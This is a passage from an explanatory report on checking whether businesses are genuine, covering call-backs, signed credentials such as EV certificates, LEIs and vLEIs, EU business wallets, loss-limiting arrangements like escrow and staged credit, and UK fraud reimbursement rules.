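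A call-back is a simpler and stronger check. The checker ends the conversation, finds a number independently, rings it and asks for the person. If the Arup employee had rung the finance chief on a number from the company's own directory before paying, the fraud would very likely have failed. The checker has to make the call, because a caller can make any number appear on the recipient's screen. Call-backs fail if the number came from the fraudster, if someone has diverted the line, or if the person who answers is an accomplice. They work best for established organisations, because the only number for a two-month-old company may be the one its founder published.

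People who already know each other can confirm who they are talking to by asking about something only the two of them know. In 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. He asked the caller which book he had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A new supplier and a new customer can't use this check because they have no shared history.

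An in-person meeting requires someone to travel, show their face to witnesses and cameras, and come within reach of the local police, which a fraudster working from another country would rather avoid. The meeting doesn't establish that the visitor has authority to act for the company, so the checker should confirm the visitor's role by calling the company on an independently found number. A persuasive fraudster may also be more convincing in person than online.

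### The methods compared

The table applies the four tests for a lasting signal to each method.

| Method | Source outside the company's control? | Does the cost recur for each fake? | Time or accomplices needed? | Named person at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from a bank's central office | Yes | Yes, a real balance or a bribe | An insider with authority | Yes, whoever signs |
| Confirmation from customers | Yes, unless they are friends | Yes, for each customer | Accomplices | Yes, whoever signs |
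| Bank data with consent | Yes, but the company chooses its payments | Partly, since the same money can circulate | Months, and usually accomplices | The account holder, if the identity is genuine |
| Tax and payroll records | Partly, since the company files the figures | Yes, in tax | Months or years | Yes, whoever signs the return |
| Customs data | Partly, since the shipper describes the cargo | Yes, in freight | Some of both | Yes, whoever makes the declaration |
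| Invoices cleared by a tax agency | Partly, since the seller writes them | Little beyond tax | A customer who stays silent | Yes, the issuer |
| Unannounced visit | Yes | Yes, in rent and staff | People on site every day | Weakly |
| Stock count | Yes, if the counter chooses the items | Yes, though goods can move between sites | Warehouse staff | Weakly |
| Satellite images | Yes | Only if the fabricator can't point to someone else's site | Years, for an old site | No |
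| Test purchase | Yes | Yes, but small | Little | No |
| Video call | No | Hardly | One person, or none | No |
| Call-back to an independently found number | Yes | Yes, if it takes an accomplice | An accomplice at the number | Weakly |
| Meeting in person | Partly | Yes, someone must appear | Usually an accomplice | Yes, if the person is identifiable |

A second good result from the same source adds little to the first. A bank confirmation and an open-banking feed both come from the bank, so circular payments would mislead a lender in both. A lender with time for only two checks would do better to pair the bank data with a call to a customer or a visit to see whether the goods exist.

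## Digitally signed company credentials

Digital signatures make it safer to accept a bank's letter from the company being checked. If the bank signs the letter digitally, the checker can tell whether the bank issued it and whether anyone has changed it since.

### What a valid signature proves

A signer has two linked keys, both very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, software reduces it to a short number called a hash, which changes if somebody alters even a comma. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the document.

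A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the document's hash is 4. The signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. The recipient divides 16³, or 4,096, by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the document so that its hash is 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the new version, the forger needs the private key, which anyone could work out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor those in a useful time.

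A verifiable credential is a signed statement about somebody, in a standard format that software can read. The issuer, such as a bank or a register, checks a fact and signs the statement. The holder, in this case a company, keeps it in a digital wallet, an app that stores credentials and keys. When a verifier, such as a lender, asks for the credential, its software makes four checks:

1. Does the signature fit the statement?
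2. Does the public key belong to the issuer? The software usually looks this up in a published list of trusted issuers.
3. Does the company presenting the credential control the key named in it? The verifier sends a random number for the company to sign, so a thief who has copied only the file can't use it.
4. Is the credential still valid? Issuers cannot recall a file from someone else's computer, so they publish which credentials they have revoked.

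If all four checks pass, the verifier knows that somebody with the named issuer's private key made this statement and that nobody has altered it. That somebody is the issuer, unless a thief has the key. The verifier still doesn't know whether the statement is true.

Checking a digital signature is still a big improvement on examining a PDF for odd fonts. Better image generators make forged bank statements more convincing, but they don't help a forger produce the bank's digital signature.

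### The second Stripe, Inc

Signed company credentials have long been used on the web. Stripe's *TLS Certificates* explains that every secure website has a certificate containing the site's address, information about its owner, the certificate's validity period and the name of the certificate authority that signed it. An ordinary certificate shows only that someone controls the web address, so an imitation shop can have one too. Extended validation (EV) certificates, introduced in 2007, also include the company's legal name, which the authority has checked. Browsers used to display that name next to the address, often in green.

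In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll lawfully registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments firm of that name is a Delaware company, and each American state keeps its own register. The certificate authority Comodo then issued Carroll an extended validation (EV) certificate for his company. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him as saying he spent less than an hour and about $177. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* reports that the incorporation cost $100 and the certificate $77, and that Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address.

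An extra $177 would not have deterred the fabricator in the earlier example, whose average profit per attempt would have fallen only from $580 to $403.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. Carroll complained on social media, which brought the case to senior management's attention, according to *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, the company's own account under its later name, Sectigo. In April, Hardeman (2018) complained on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that another authority had now certified the Kentucky company. He called this "technically not a mis-issuance" but a significant problem for the case for EV certificates. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on certificates for Google's Chrome browser, agreed that the new certificate complied fully with the EV rules. Carroll pointed out that Comodo had taken at least four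 months to revoke his earlier one.

Revocation is meant for certificates with false information or stolen keys, but Carroll's certificate was accurate. An authority that revokes it anyway has to decide which of two lawful companies deserves the name, a question normally left to trademark courts. A small honest firm with an unlucky name could lose its certificate in the same way. Names can also mislead without imitating anyone. Another researcher, James Burton, registered a British company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an EV certificate for it, so browsers displayed those words as if they were the result of a check.

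Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018. In the autumn of 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that users see only if they click beside the address.

By then there was good evidence that few people used the indicator. In a 2007 experiment by Collin Jackson and colleagues, 27 people classified 12 websites as genuine or fraudulent, and the EV display did not help them spot either of the two attacks it was tested against. Those who had read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely to call a site genuine, whether or not it was. The sample was tiny, but in a much larger study, *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google removed the indicator for some Chrome users and found that most measures of their behaviour did not change. They also tested 14 variations on how browsers display a site's identity, and none significantly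 improved people's understanding of whose login page they were looking at.

These studies are about ordinary people browsing the web. A bank clerk told to open the certificate would presumably do better, and software could do better still, because an EV certificate also contains the company's registration number and the state that registered it. The display failed partly because it reduced these details to a name, which two companies can share. A program that knew the Delaware company's number would have rejected the Kentucky company's certificate.

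### A number instead of a name

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that belongs to a single company, fund or other organisation, so two companies called Stripe, Inc would have different LEIs. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss non-profit, oversees the organisations that issue the codes, and anyone can look up a record for free.

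GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, but an active LEI can be out of date. Holders are supposed to renew every year, when the issuer checks the details again, yet only 62% of LEIs were in good standing, leaving almost 1.2 million that were not. The renewal rate was 57.1%, down from 61.9% in the third quarter of 2022, when there were 2.12 million active LEIs, according to *Higher data quality due to increasing renewal rate in the third quarter*, a post on an LEI seller's website.

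Renewal depends heavily on whether anyone requires it. Japan's renewal rate was 89.8% and India's was 78.5%, while 97.8% of holders in China did not renew. LEI Worldwide, another seller, calculated from GLEIF's April 2026 statistics that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed. The figure was 15% in India, where the central bank ties LEIs to companies' dealings with their banks. A lapsed LEI is therefore a very weak warning sign for an American firm and a somewhat stronger one for an Indian firm.

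Few British companies have an LEI, so coverage is also low. About 224,000 British entities appear in GLEIF's ownership figures, which include nearly every LEI holder. That is fewer than one for every 20 companies on the British register, and some of the holders are funds rather than companies. If 55% of these LEIs have lapsed, only about 2% of British companies have a current one.

The record also proves only a limited amount. For 87.9% of LEIs, the issuer had fully corroborated the name and address, meaning that it found enough information in authoritative public sources to support what the company had supplied. For a company, that source is usually the company register, so the LEI mostly repeats the register's evidence and has the same weaknesses. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gives an average quality score of 99.99 for February, but this score measures how well records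 meet GLEIF's own data rules and can be that high even when more than a third of the records are out of date.

LEI records contain even less information about who controls a company. GLEIF asks each holder for its parent, defined as the organisation that includes it in consolidated accounts, and 89% report that they have none. A person who owns a company outright is not a parent in this sense, so an entry with no parent is normal and isn't a sign that nobody controls the company.

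### From GLEIF to an employee

Anyone can copy an LEI from the public database, so quoting one doesn't prove any connection to the company. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds signatures in a chain that runs from GLEIF down to individual employees.

1. GLEIF vets an issuer and gives it a credential of its own. Under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), this enables the issuer to issue, verify and revoke credentials for companies and their staff. GLEIF can revoke it if the issuer does not pass its annual requalification.
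2. The issuer gives the company a credential containing its LEI. According to Ubisecure, which sells LEIs, the company's representatives first prove that they control their keys. One of the issuer's staff then enters the company's details, and two of them sign.
3. A representative of the company approves a credential for an employee. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Authorization vLEI Credential Framework* (2025) requires the approval to include the employee's own cryptographic identifier, which ties the role to that person's keys.
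4. The issuer checks the employee's name and role and signs a credential stating, for example, that she is the finance director.

When the finance director signs a payment order, the recipient's software checks her signature against her role credential, that credential against the company's, the company's against the issuer's, and the issuer's against GLEIF. If anyone has revoked a credential in this chain, the check fails.

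The fourth step is harder to assess than the others. GLEIF's *Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) includes examples of the documents an issuer may accept as proof of a role. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) allows the company, the employee "and/or" public sources to satisfy a later request to verify the role. That is sensible for an established firm, since a company decides who its finance director is. But a synthetic business can also appoint a finance director, and a recruit paid £500 to be a director can hold both a passport and a digital wallet.

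Adoption is at an early stage. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* records that six qualified vLEI issuers joined during the year, but that figure doesn't show how many companies hold a credential. Only companies with a current LEI can get a vLEI, so a British bank that required a vLEI from every business customer would turn away about 98% of companies.

### Seals and wallets in the European Union

Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, a person makes an electronic signature and a company applies an electronic seal. For a "qualified" seal, a supervised provider must verify the company's identity before issuing the certificate, and courts in every member state must presume that the sealed data are intact and came from that company. The seal does not identify the employee who applied it. If a qualified provider's breach of its duties causes a loss, the law presumes that the provider was at fault unless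 the provider proves otherwise.

The European Business Wallet, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 in *Establishment of European Business Wallets*, would build on this. A company could use a wallet to identify itself, seal documents, receive official notices and present signed attestations from trusted issuers. The Council of the European Union's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026), the version ministers considered in June, would open wallets to businesses of every size, including sole traders, and give these actions the same legal effect as their paper equivalents. Public bodies would have to accept them. Biometric Update's *EU Council advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity* reports that providers would verify representatives' identities and that the wallets would meet the "high" assurance level, the strictest in EU law.

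Under the Council's text, a company could assign roles to its staff within the wallet, but these would be technical permissions that do not create or limit anyone's legal power to represent the company. A supplier who receives a contract from a wallet user would therefore still need to know whether that user has the authority to bind the company.

The European Business Wallets proposal is not yet law. The Council announced its negotiating position in June, aiming for a final agreement before the end of 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *European business wallets*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament gave the draft a first approval in September (MLex, *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval*, 2026). In late October, the legislative tracker BILL still listed it as under negotiation between the two institutions (*Establishment of European Business Wallets*, 2026).

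Some governments doubt that the wallet needs its own law. Slovenia raised this doubt in comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), and insisted that business registers must remain the authentic source. The wallet's supporters have little reason to disagree about the registers, since a wallet can carry a register's statement across a border intact but can't make it more accurate.

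### Badges and marked images

A verification badge on a social network is a looser kind of credential, because each platform sets its own rules for granting one and can change them. X, formerly Twitter, began selling its blue tick in November 2022, and within days an account with one impersonated the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced free insulin. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because people could buy "verified" status without any meaningful check on who they were.

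Other badges involve real checks of an identity document, a company's paperwork or an email address at the company's domain. The email check proves only that someone can read mail at that address, and whoever registered the domain can create as many addresses as they like. A badge also stays on an account after a thief takes over the account, as happened with some of the fake start-ups that targeted cryptocurrency owners. A checker should find out what the platform verified and when, and treat the badge as no evidence if the platform doesn't explain.

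Pictures can also carry digital signatures. C2PA, a standard from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, lets a camera or editing program add a signed record of how it made or changed a file. In principle, the record can show that a photograph came from a particular model of camera and that nobody has edited it. But in September 2025 Nikon had to revoke the certificates for its service after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken.

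Even a perfect record is little evidence that a company is real. Someone faking a company can photograph another firm's warehouse with a camera that signs its images, and the record will correctly show that the photograph is unedited. A record showing that AI made an image is poor evidence of fraud, since many real firms use such images. A missing record also means very little, because most pictures have none and many websites strip it from uploaded files.

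### Which frauds a credential would stop

Signed credentials are good at exposing people who falsely claim to act for a real company, but they are much less effective against fake companies or real people who sign false statements. The cases in earlier sections fall fairly clearly into one group or the other.

| Case | Would signed credentials have stopped it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arup video call | Probably | The impostors could not have signed a payment order with the finance chief's key |
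| HPS loans | Probably | Emails from imitation domains would have had no signature leading back to the real carriers |
| Wirecard's Philippine bank certificates | Possibly | Junior branch staff should not hold a credential for confirming balances |
| U.S. Foodservice | No | Employees of real suppliers were willing to sign inflated figures |
| iLearningEngines | No | Many of the alleged customers were legal entities whose owners would have signed |
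| Madbird | No | The company was registered and had a real director |

Each "probably" depends on the checker insisting on a signature, but HPS's lenders went years without even checking the email domains. While coverage is this low, a borrower can also say, usually truthfully, that its customers don't use such credentials.

Issuers make mistakes, but supporters of signed credentials point out that a false credential, unlike a forged PDF, can be traced through its signature to an issuer that can be sued, fined or removed from the trusted list. For example, in 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that issued web certificates, and created more than 500 false ones, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Since then, authorities have had to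 enter their certificates in public logs, where outsiders can look for false ones.

DigiNotar's case also shows how much damage a thief can do before anyone notices. Someone who steals an issuer's key can create fake credentials that look perfect, and someone who steals a company's key can sign as its finance director until the key is revoked. A firm gains little from signed credentials if it keeps its key on the laptop it uses for email. Calling back on a known number is still worthwhile for large payments.

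The supporters' argument also concerns false statements, but an issuer that certifies a shell company usually hasn't made one. On the day of signing, the company exists and its director is a real person. The credential doesn't cover whether the company has customers or can pay its debts, so nobody can hold the issuer responsible if the company turns out to have no trade or money. Making issuers responsible for more would mean paying them to investigate more. At present the applicant usually pays and can choose among issuers, which favours cheap, quick checks. LEI Worldwide suspects that American and British providers already compete on issuing LEIs and not on keeping them current.

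## Limiting losses when verification stays uncertain

A buyer or lender that has run every check it can afford, and still doesn't know whether a company will deliver or repay, can arrange the deal so that a fake company would gain little.

The break-even condition shows why this works. In the earlier example, 30% of fakes pass, each success brings in $2,000, and each attempt costs $20.

| Change | Pass rate | Gain from a success | Average profit per attempt |
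|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $2,000 | $580 |
| Halve the pass rate | 15% | $2,000 | $280 |
| Halve the early gain | 30% | $1,000 | $280 |
| Halve both | 15% | $1,000 | $130 |
| Cut the gain to $67 | 30% | $67 | About zero |

Halving the amount a fake company can take reduces expected losses as much as halving its chance of passing verification. The effect lasts longer, because better image generators can help more fakes pass but don't affect a $1,000 credit limit. But a low limit also restricts honest customers, and a fabricator may respond by opening twice as many accounts. The limit therefore works best if it covers all accounts that share a phone number, device or bank account.

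### Holding the money back

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so a seller with nothing to send doesn't get paid, however good its website is. The buyer has to choose the escrow firm, because a fabricator can build a fake one as easily as a fake shop. If a courier's tracking record is enough to release the money, the seller can get paid by posting an empty box. Payment on delivery has the same weakness when the courier collects the money before the buyer opens the parcel.

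Exporters can use a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents specified documents, such as proof of shipment. The bank checks the documents but not the goods, so it may pay a seller who forges proof of shipment.

Marketplaces often delay payouts to new sellers so that buyers have time to complain. The delay can be expensive for an honest seller. A shop that takes $10,000 a week and waits two weeks for its money has $20,000 tied up that it could have spent on stock.

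These arrangements are less common than their advantages might suggest. *Poultry in Motion* (Antràs and Foley, 2015) examined the transactions of one American exporter of frozen and refrigerated food. Its customers mostly paid in advance or after delivery (on open account) and made much less use of letters of credit, so one side usually carried the whole risk.

### Starting small

The risk can shift from one firm to the other as they get to know each other. Kohn, Luttini and colleagues (2026) found in *International Trade Finance and Learning Dynamics* that new Chilean exporters relied on payment in advance at first and gradually began to offer credit as relationships matured.

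Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why newcomers face worse terms wherever new identities are easy to get. In their model, randomly matched players either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat, change names and cheat again.

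The remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players. An honest newcomer loses 1 in such a meeting and can then earn 1 in every later round. Someone who changes names each round is treated as a newcomer every time and can never earn more than 0 from an established player. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. Some unfairness to honest newcomers therefore results when identities are easy to create, and a company with a generated website is very easy to create.

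A supplier can limit its losses by starting a new customer on a low credit limit and raising it as the customer pays. Suppose a wholesaler gives a new shop $1,000 of goods on credit, then doubles the limit each time the shop pays, up to $8,000. If the shop is fake and its fabricator can resell the goods for 70% of their price, defaulting on a first order of $8,000 would bring in $5,600. Under the rising limit, the fabricator must first pay for $7,000 of goods and loses $2,100 reselling them, which reduces the gain to $3,500. The scheme also takes months, during which the wholesaler may notice something wrong.

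The scheme still makes a profit of $3,500. America LLC, the invented borrower in the Federal Reserve's example, used the same patient approach. Increases in a limit should therefore depend on evidence of real trade, such as wages and sales to unconnected customers, as well as on-time payment.

### Deposits, guarantees and insurance

A deposit that a seller forfeits for fraud comes close to Spence's ideal signal, because it costs dishonest sellers far more than honest ones. In the $2,000 example, a deposit of $580 would remove the fabricator's profit if the marketplace kept it from every fake applicant, including those it rejected. If the marketplace refunds rejected applicants, only the fakes that pass can lose the deposit, so it has to be about $1,933. An honest firm gets the deposit back, but at an interest rate of 10%, tying up $1,933 costs it $193 a year.

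That may still be too much for a firm with little cash. Friedman and Resnick reach a similar conclusion about entry fees, which let people trust newcomers but keep out those who expect to earn little.

A guarantee is useful only if the guarantor exists and can pay. America LLC's guarantor did not exist. HPS's lenders had a personal guarantee from Bankim Brahmbhatt, but ended up suing him while he was in bankruptcy proceedings. A bank guarantee is stronger, provided that the beneficiary confirms it with the bank's central office. Trade credit insurance pays a supplier when a customer doesn't, but policies normally cover only genuine debts, so a lender that has advanced money against invented invoices may not be covered.

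### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone tricks a person into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Receiving banks generally paid nothing before, so they now have a direct interest in checking that the companies they open accounts for are real.

The scheme excludes most larger companies. It covers individuals, small charities and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. It doesn't cover card payments, transfers abroad, or disputes with a genuine seller about quality. Banks must repay up to £85,000 per claim, but they may deduct £100 and may refuse careless customers unless they were vulnerable.

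The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gives losses for all accounts, including those the scheme doesn't cover. The percentages in the table are calculated from its figures for 2025.

| Type of APP fraud | Lost from business accounts | Share returned | Lost from personal accounts | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods or services that never arrive | £11.3m | 59% | £106.8m | 80% |
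| Fake investments | £17.6m | 41% | £203.8m | 49% |
| Redirected invoice payments | £28.0m | 38% | £13.3m | 71% |
| All types | £75.6m | 46% | £500.8m | 64% |

The business figures include microenterprises, so larger companies may well have recovered less than 46%.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that the value of fraud over the main transfer system was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million a year.

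It is uncertain how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the banks that previously had the most, which supports the idea that incentives mattered. But fraudsters also seem to have moved to payments outside the scheme. UK Finance reports that losses on international transfers rose from £49.9 million to £69.6 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million if the scheme drove most of the growth in international fraud and if frauds that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others.

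Banks rejected only 3% of reimbursement claims for lack of care in the scheme's first 18 months, according to the regulator's running data (PSR, 2026). This is weak evidence against the argument, often made by opponents, that reimbursement makes people careless. Only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the scheme, and it can't make people careless if they don't know it exists. The regulator planned a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the scheme (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026).

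Under another British law, in force since September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. CPS's *Organisations must prepare now for new fraud prevention law* sets out the prosecutors' approach. An organisation is large if it meets two of the three thresholds that Gordons' *New offence of ‘failure to prevent fraud’ takes effect* (2025) lists: more than 250 employees, £36 million in turnover and £18 million in assets.

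Few fake companies are that big, and a bank deceived by a fake company does not commit the offence. The law is more relevant to accomplices inside real firms. If sales staff at a large supplier signed false confirmations to keep a customer, as employees of U.S. Foodservice's suppliers allegedly did, the supplier might have to show what it had done to stop them. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case after a year, which is unsurprising given how long such investigations take. Clifford Chance expects prosecutors often to prefer a separate route. Since June 2026, that route has made it easier to hold a company responsible for its senior managers' crimes without showing that the company was meant to benefit.

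Other parties in the chain seldom pay the victim:

- Marketplaces. EU law generally shields them from liability for what sellers post until they know about a problem. They lose this protection under consumer law if their pages would lead an ordinary shopper to think that the marketplace itself was selling the goods.
- Auditors. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that auditors normally owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to outsiders who rely on the accounts when buying shares. A lender who wants to be able to sue usually needs the auditor to accept responsibility to it in writing.
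- Incorporation agents. Authorities can fine or close them, but a supplier that loses money to a shell company has no contract with the agent that formed it and would struggle to recover anything.

Some of those Frontier Economics consulted objected that reimbursement puts the burden on banks when much of the fraud starts elsewhere. UK Finance's data partly support this objection. In 2025, 66% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases began online, but these made up only 32% of losses.

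### What stricter checks cost honest firms

Every extra check delays real companies. *Banking on Small Business* (2025), a Federation of Small Businesses report on Northern Ireland, puts the average time to open a business account at 31 days. Until the account opens, a new firm may be unable to take payments or pay staff properly. Checks also require owners to hand over passports, selfies and home addresses, and anyone who steals these files can use the real identities to build synthetic businesses.

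Firms with thin records have the most trouble proving they are real. A foreign owner may have no local credit file, and a business run from a spare bedroom has no premises to inspect. PYMNTS's *Small Businesses Lose Vital Financing as Banks Struggle* says very small firms are often too small to justify the cost of a manual review and too opaque for automated scoring. Some applications fail for reasons unrelated to risk. ProSight's *Small Business Banking in 2026* reports that many online applications fail because of identity checks, technical faults or overcomplicated forms.

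Britain's Financial Conduct Authority collected data from 34 banks and payment firms for the year to June 2023. Its *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) reports that the middle half of them turned down between 0.2% and 11.4% of applications for business accounts and closed between 1% and 6.9% of existing ones. Businesses have a right to an account in Belgium but not in Britain.

A parliamentary inquiry later found that large banks had closed 141,620 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of the total, according to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*. The Treasury Committee's *Small businesses are facing ‘needlessly tougher’ circumstances due to actions of banks* (2024) criticises banks for often giving little or no notice. The banks attributed at least 4,214 of the closures to "risk appetite", a term with no consistent definition. The MPs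 heard that some banks had shut out lawful trades such as pawnbroking and defence.

A UK Finance spokesperson, responding for the banks in Credit Connect's *FCA sets out initial findings on bank account access and closures*, said that financial crime was the main reason for closures and refusals, and that banks closed accounts only after extensive review. The FCA found that dormant accounts were the other common reason, so many closures probably harmed nobody. None of these figures shows how many of the affected companies were honest, which both sides would need to know.

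Stricter rules could also benefit honest firms. The FCA supported more checking by Companies House because a bank that can verify a customer properly at the start may have less reason to close the account later. According to *Bank Services* (Rigby, 2025), the government introduced rules in 2025 that require British banks to give 90 days' notice before closing an account. The rules apply only to contracts agreed from 28 April 2026, so customers with older accounts don't automatically benefit.

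A marketplace can estimate whether a stricter check is worth having. Suppose that, among its 10,000 applicants, the check would stop 30 of the 60 fakes that now get through but also turn away another 2% of the 9,800 honest firms. If each fake costs $2,000, the marketplace saves $60,000 and loses 196 real sellers. It gains overall only if those sellers would have earned it less than about $306 each on average. This calculation doesn't include the sellers' own losses. Admitting doubtful applicants with a low limit and a delayed payout is often better than rejecting them, because an honest firm can then build the record it lacks.

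### Matching checks to the stake

FATF, whose standards shape banks' checks worldwide, told countries and firms in guidance from 2025 to keep controls proportionate to risk. For a single decision, a check is worth running if

chance that the company is fake × share of fakes the check catches × loss > cost of the check

If 2% of companies are fake, even a perfect check is worth at most $1.60 on an $80 purchase, $1,000 on a $50,000 contract paid in advance, and $100,000 on a $5 million investment.

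#### An $80 purchase

The shopper mainly needs to know whether the goods will arrive, and $1.60 justifies a minute or two of checking. That time is best used to confirm that the web address belongs to the intended shop, which would expose an imitation like the false Davines page, and then to pay by credit card. If nothing arrives, the card issuer can usually reverse the payment, even if the shop is a perfect fake, so looking it up in a company register would add almost no protection.

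A bank transfer is a poor choice even in Britain, because a bank may deduct £100 from a claim, so an $80 loss might not be refunded at all. Frontier Economics found that banks outside an earlier voluntary repayment scheme made a deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at banks that had joined.

#### A $50,000 supply contract

A manufacturer that wants a year's packaging from a supplier it has never used can contract for ten deliveries of $5,000 and pay for each after opening the boxes. A small supplier may reasonably ask for 30% of the first payment in advance to buy materials, which puts $1,500 at risk instead of $50,000.

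Two checks then cover most of what remains:

1. The buyer looks up the supplier in the register, rings it on an independently found number, and confirms both the contact's authority and the bank details. This answers the questions of registration and control. Staged orders don't protect a buyer who pays an impersonator for goods that a real supplier delivered.
2. The buyer calls three customers drawn at random from the full list. This tests whether the supplier operates and can handle the volume. A supplier that fails to deliver could stop the buyer's production line, which might cost far more than the packaging.

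A factory visit costing a few hundred dollars would be hard to justify here. If the supplier insisted on $15,000 in advance, the average loss to fraud would be $300, and a visit would begin to make sense.

#### A $5 million investment

An investor in a private company usually can't get the money back, so all four questions matter. At least four checks are necessary:

1. Transactions straight from the company's banks, compared with its tax and payroll records, show whether it operates.
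2. Calls to the largest customers and to a random selection of the others, on independently found numbers, test its claims about revenue.
3. A search for the owners of the biggest customers, and of the firms that receive the company's biggest payments, looks for money moving in a circle.
4. A lawyer confirms that the company exists and who owns its shares, while an investigator contacts the founders' past employers and searches court records. This covers registration and control.

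Each of the four checks catches something the others miss. If prosecutors are right about iLearningEngines, its bank would have confirmed the circular payments and people friendly to the company would have answered the phone, so only the third check would have linked those people to the payments. At the 2% base rate, spending $50,000 on all four checks is worthwhile if together they catch at least half of the fakes.

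The investor can also pay $2 million now and $3 million when the company reaches a target. The target should be something a bank or customer can confirm, such as cash received from unconnected buyers. User numbers like IRL's would be a bad choice, because a company can buy downloads. Several investors can share the cost of the checks, as long as each reads the results rather than assuming somebody else has.
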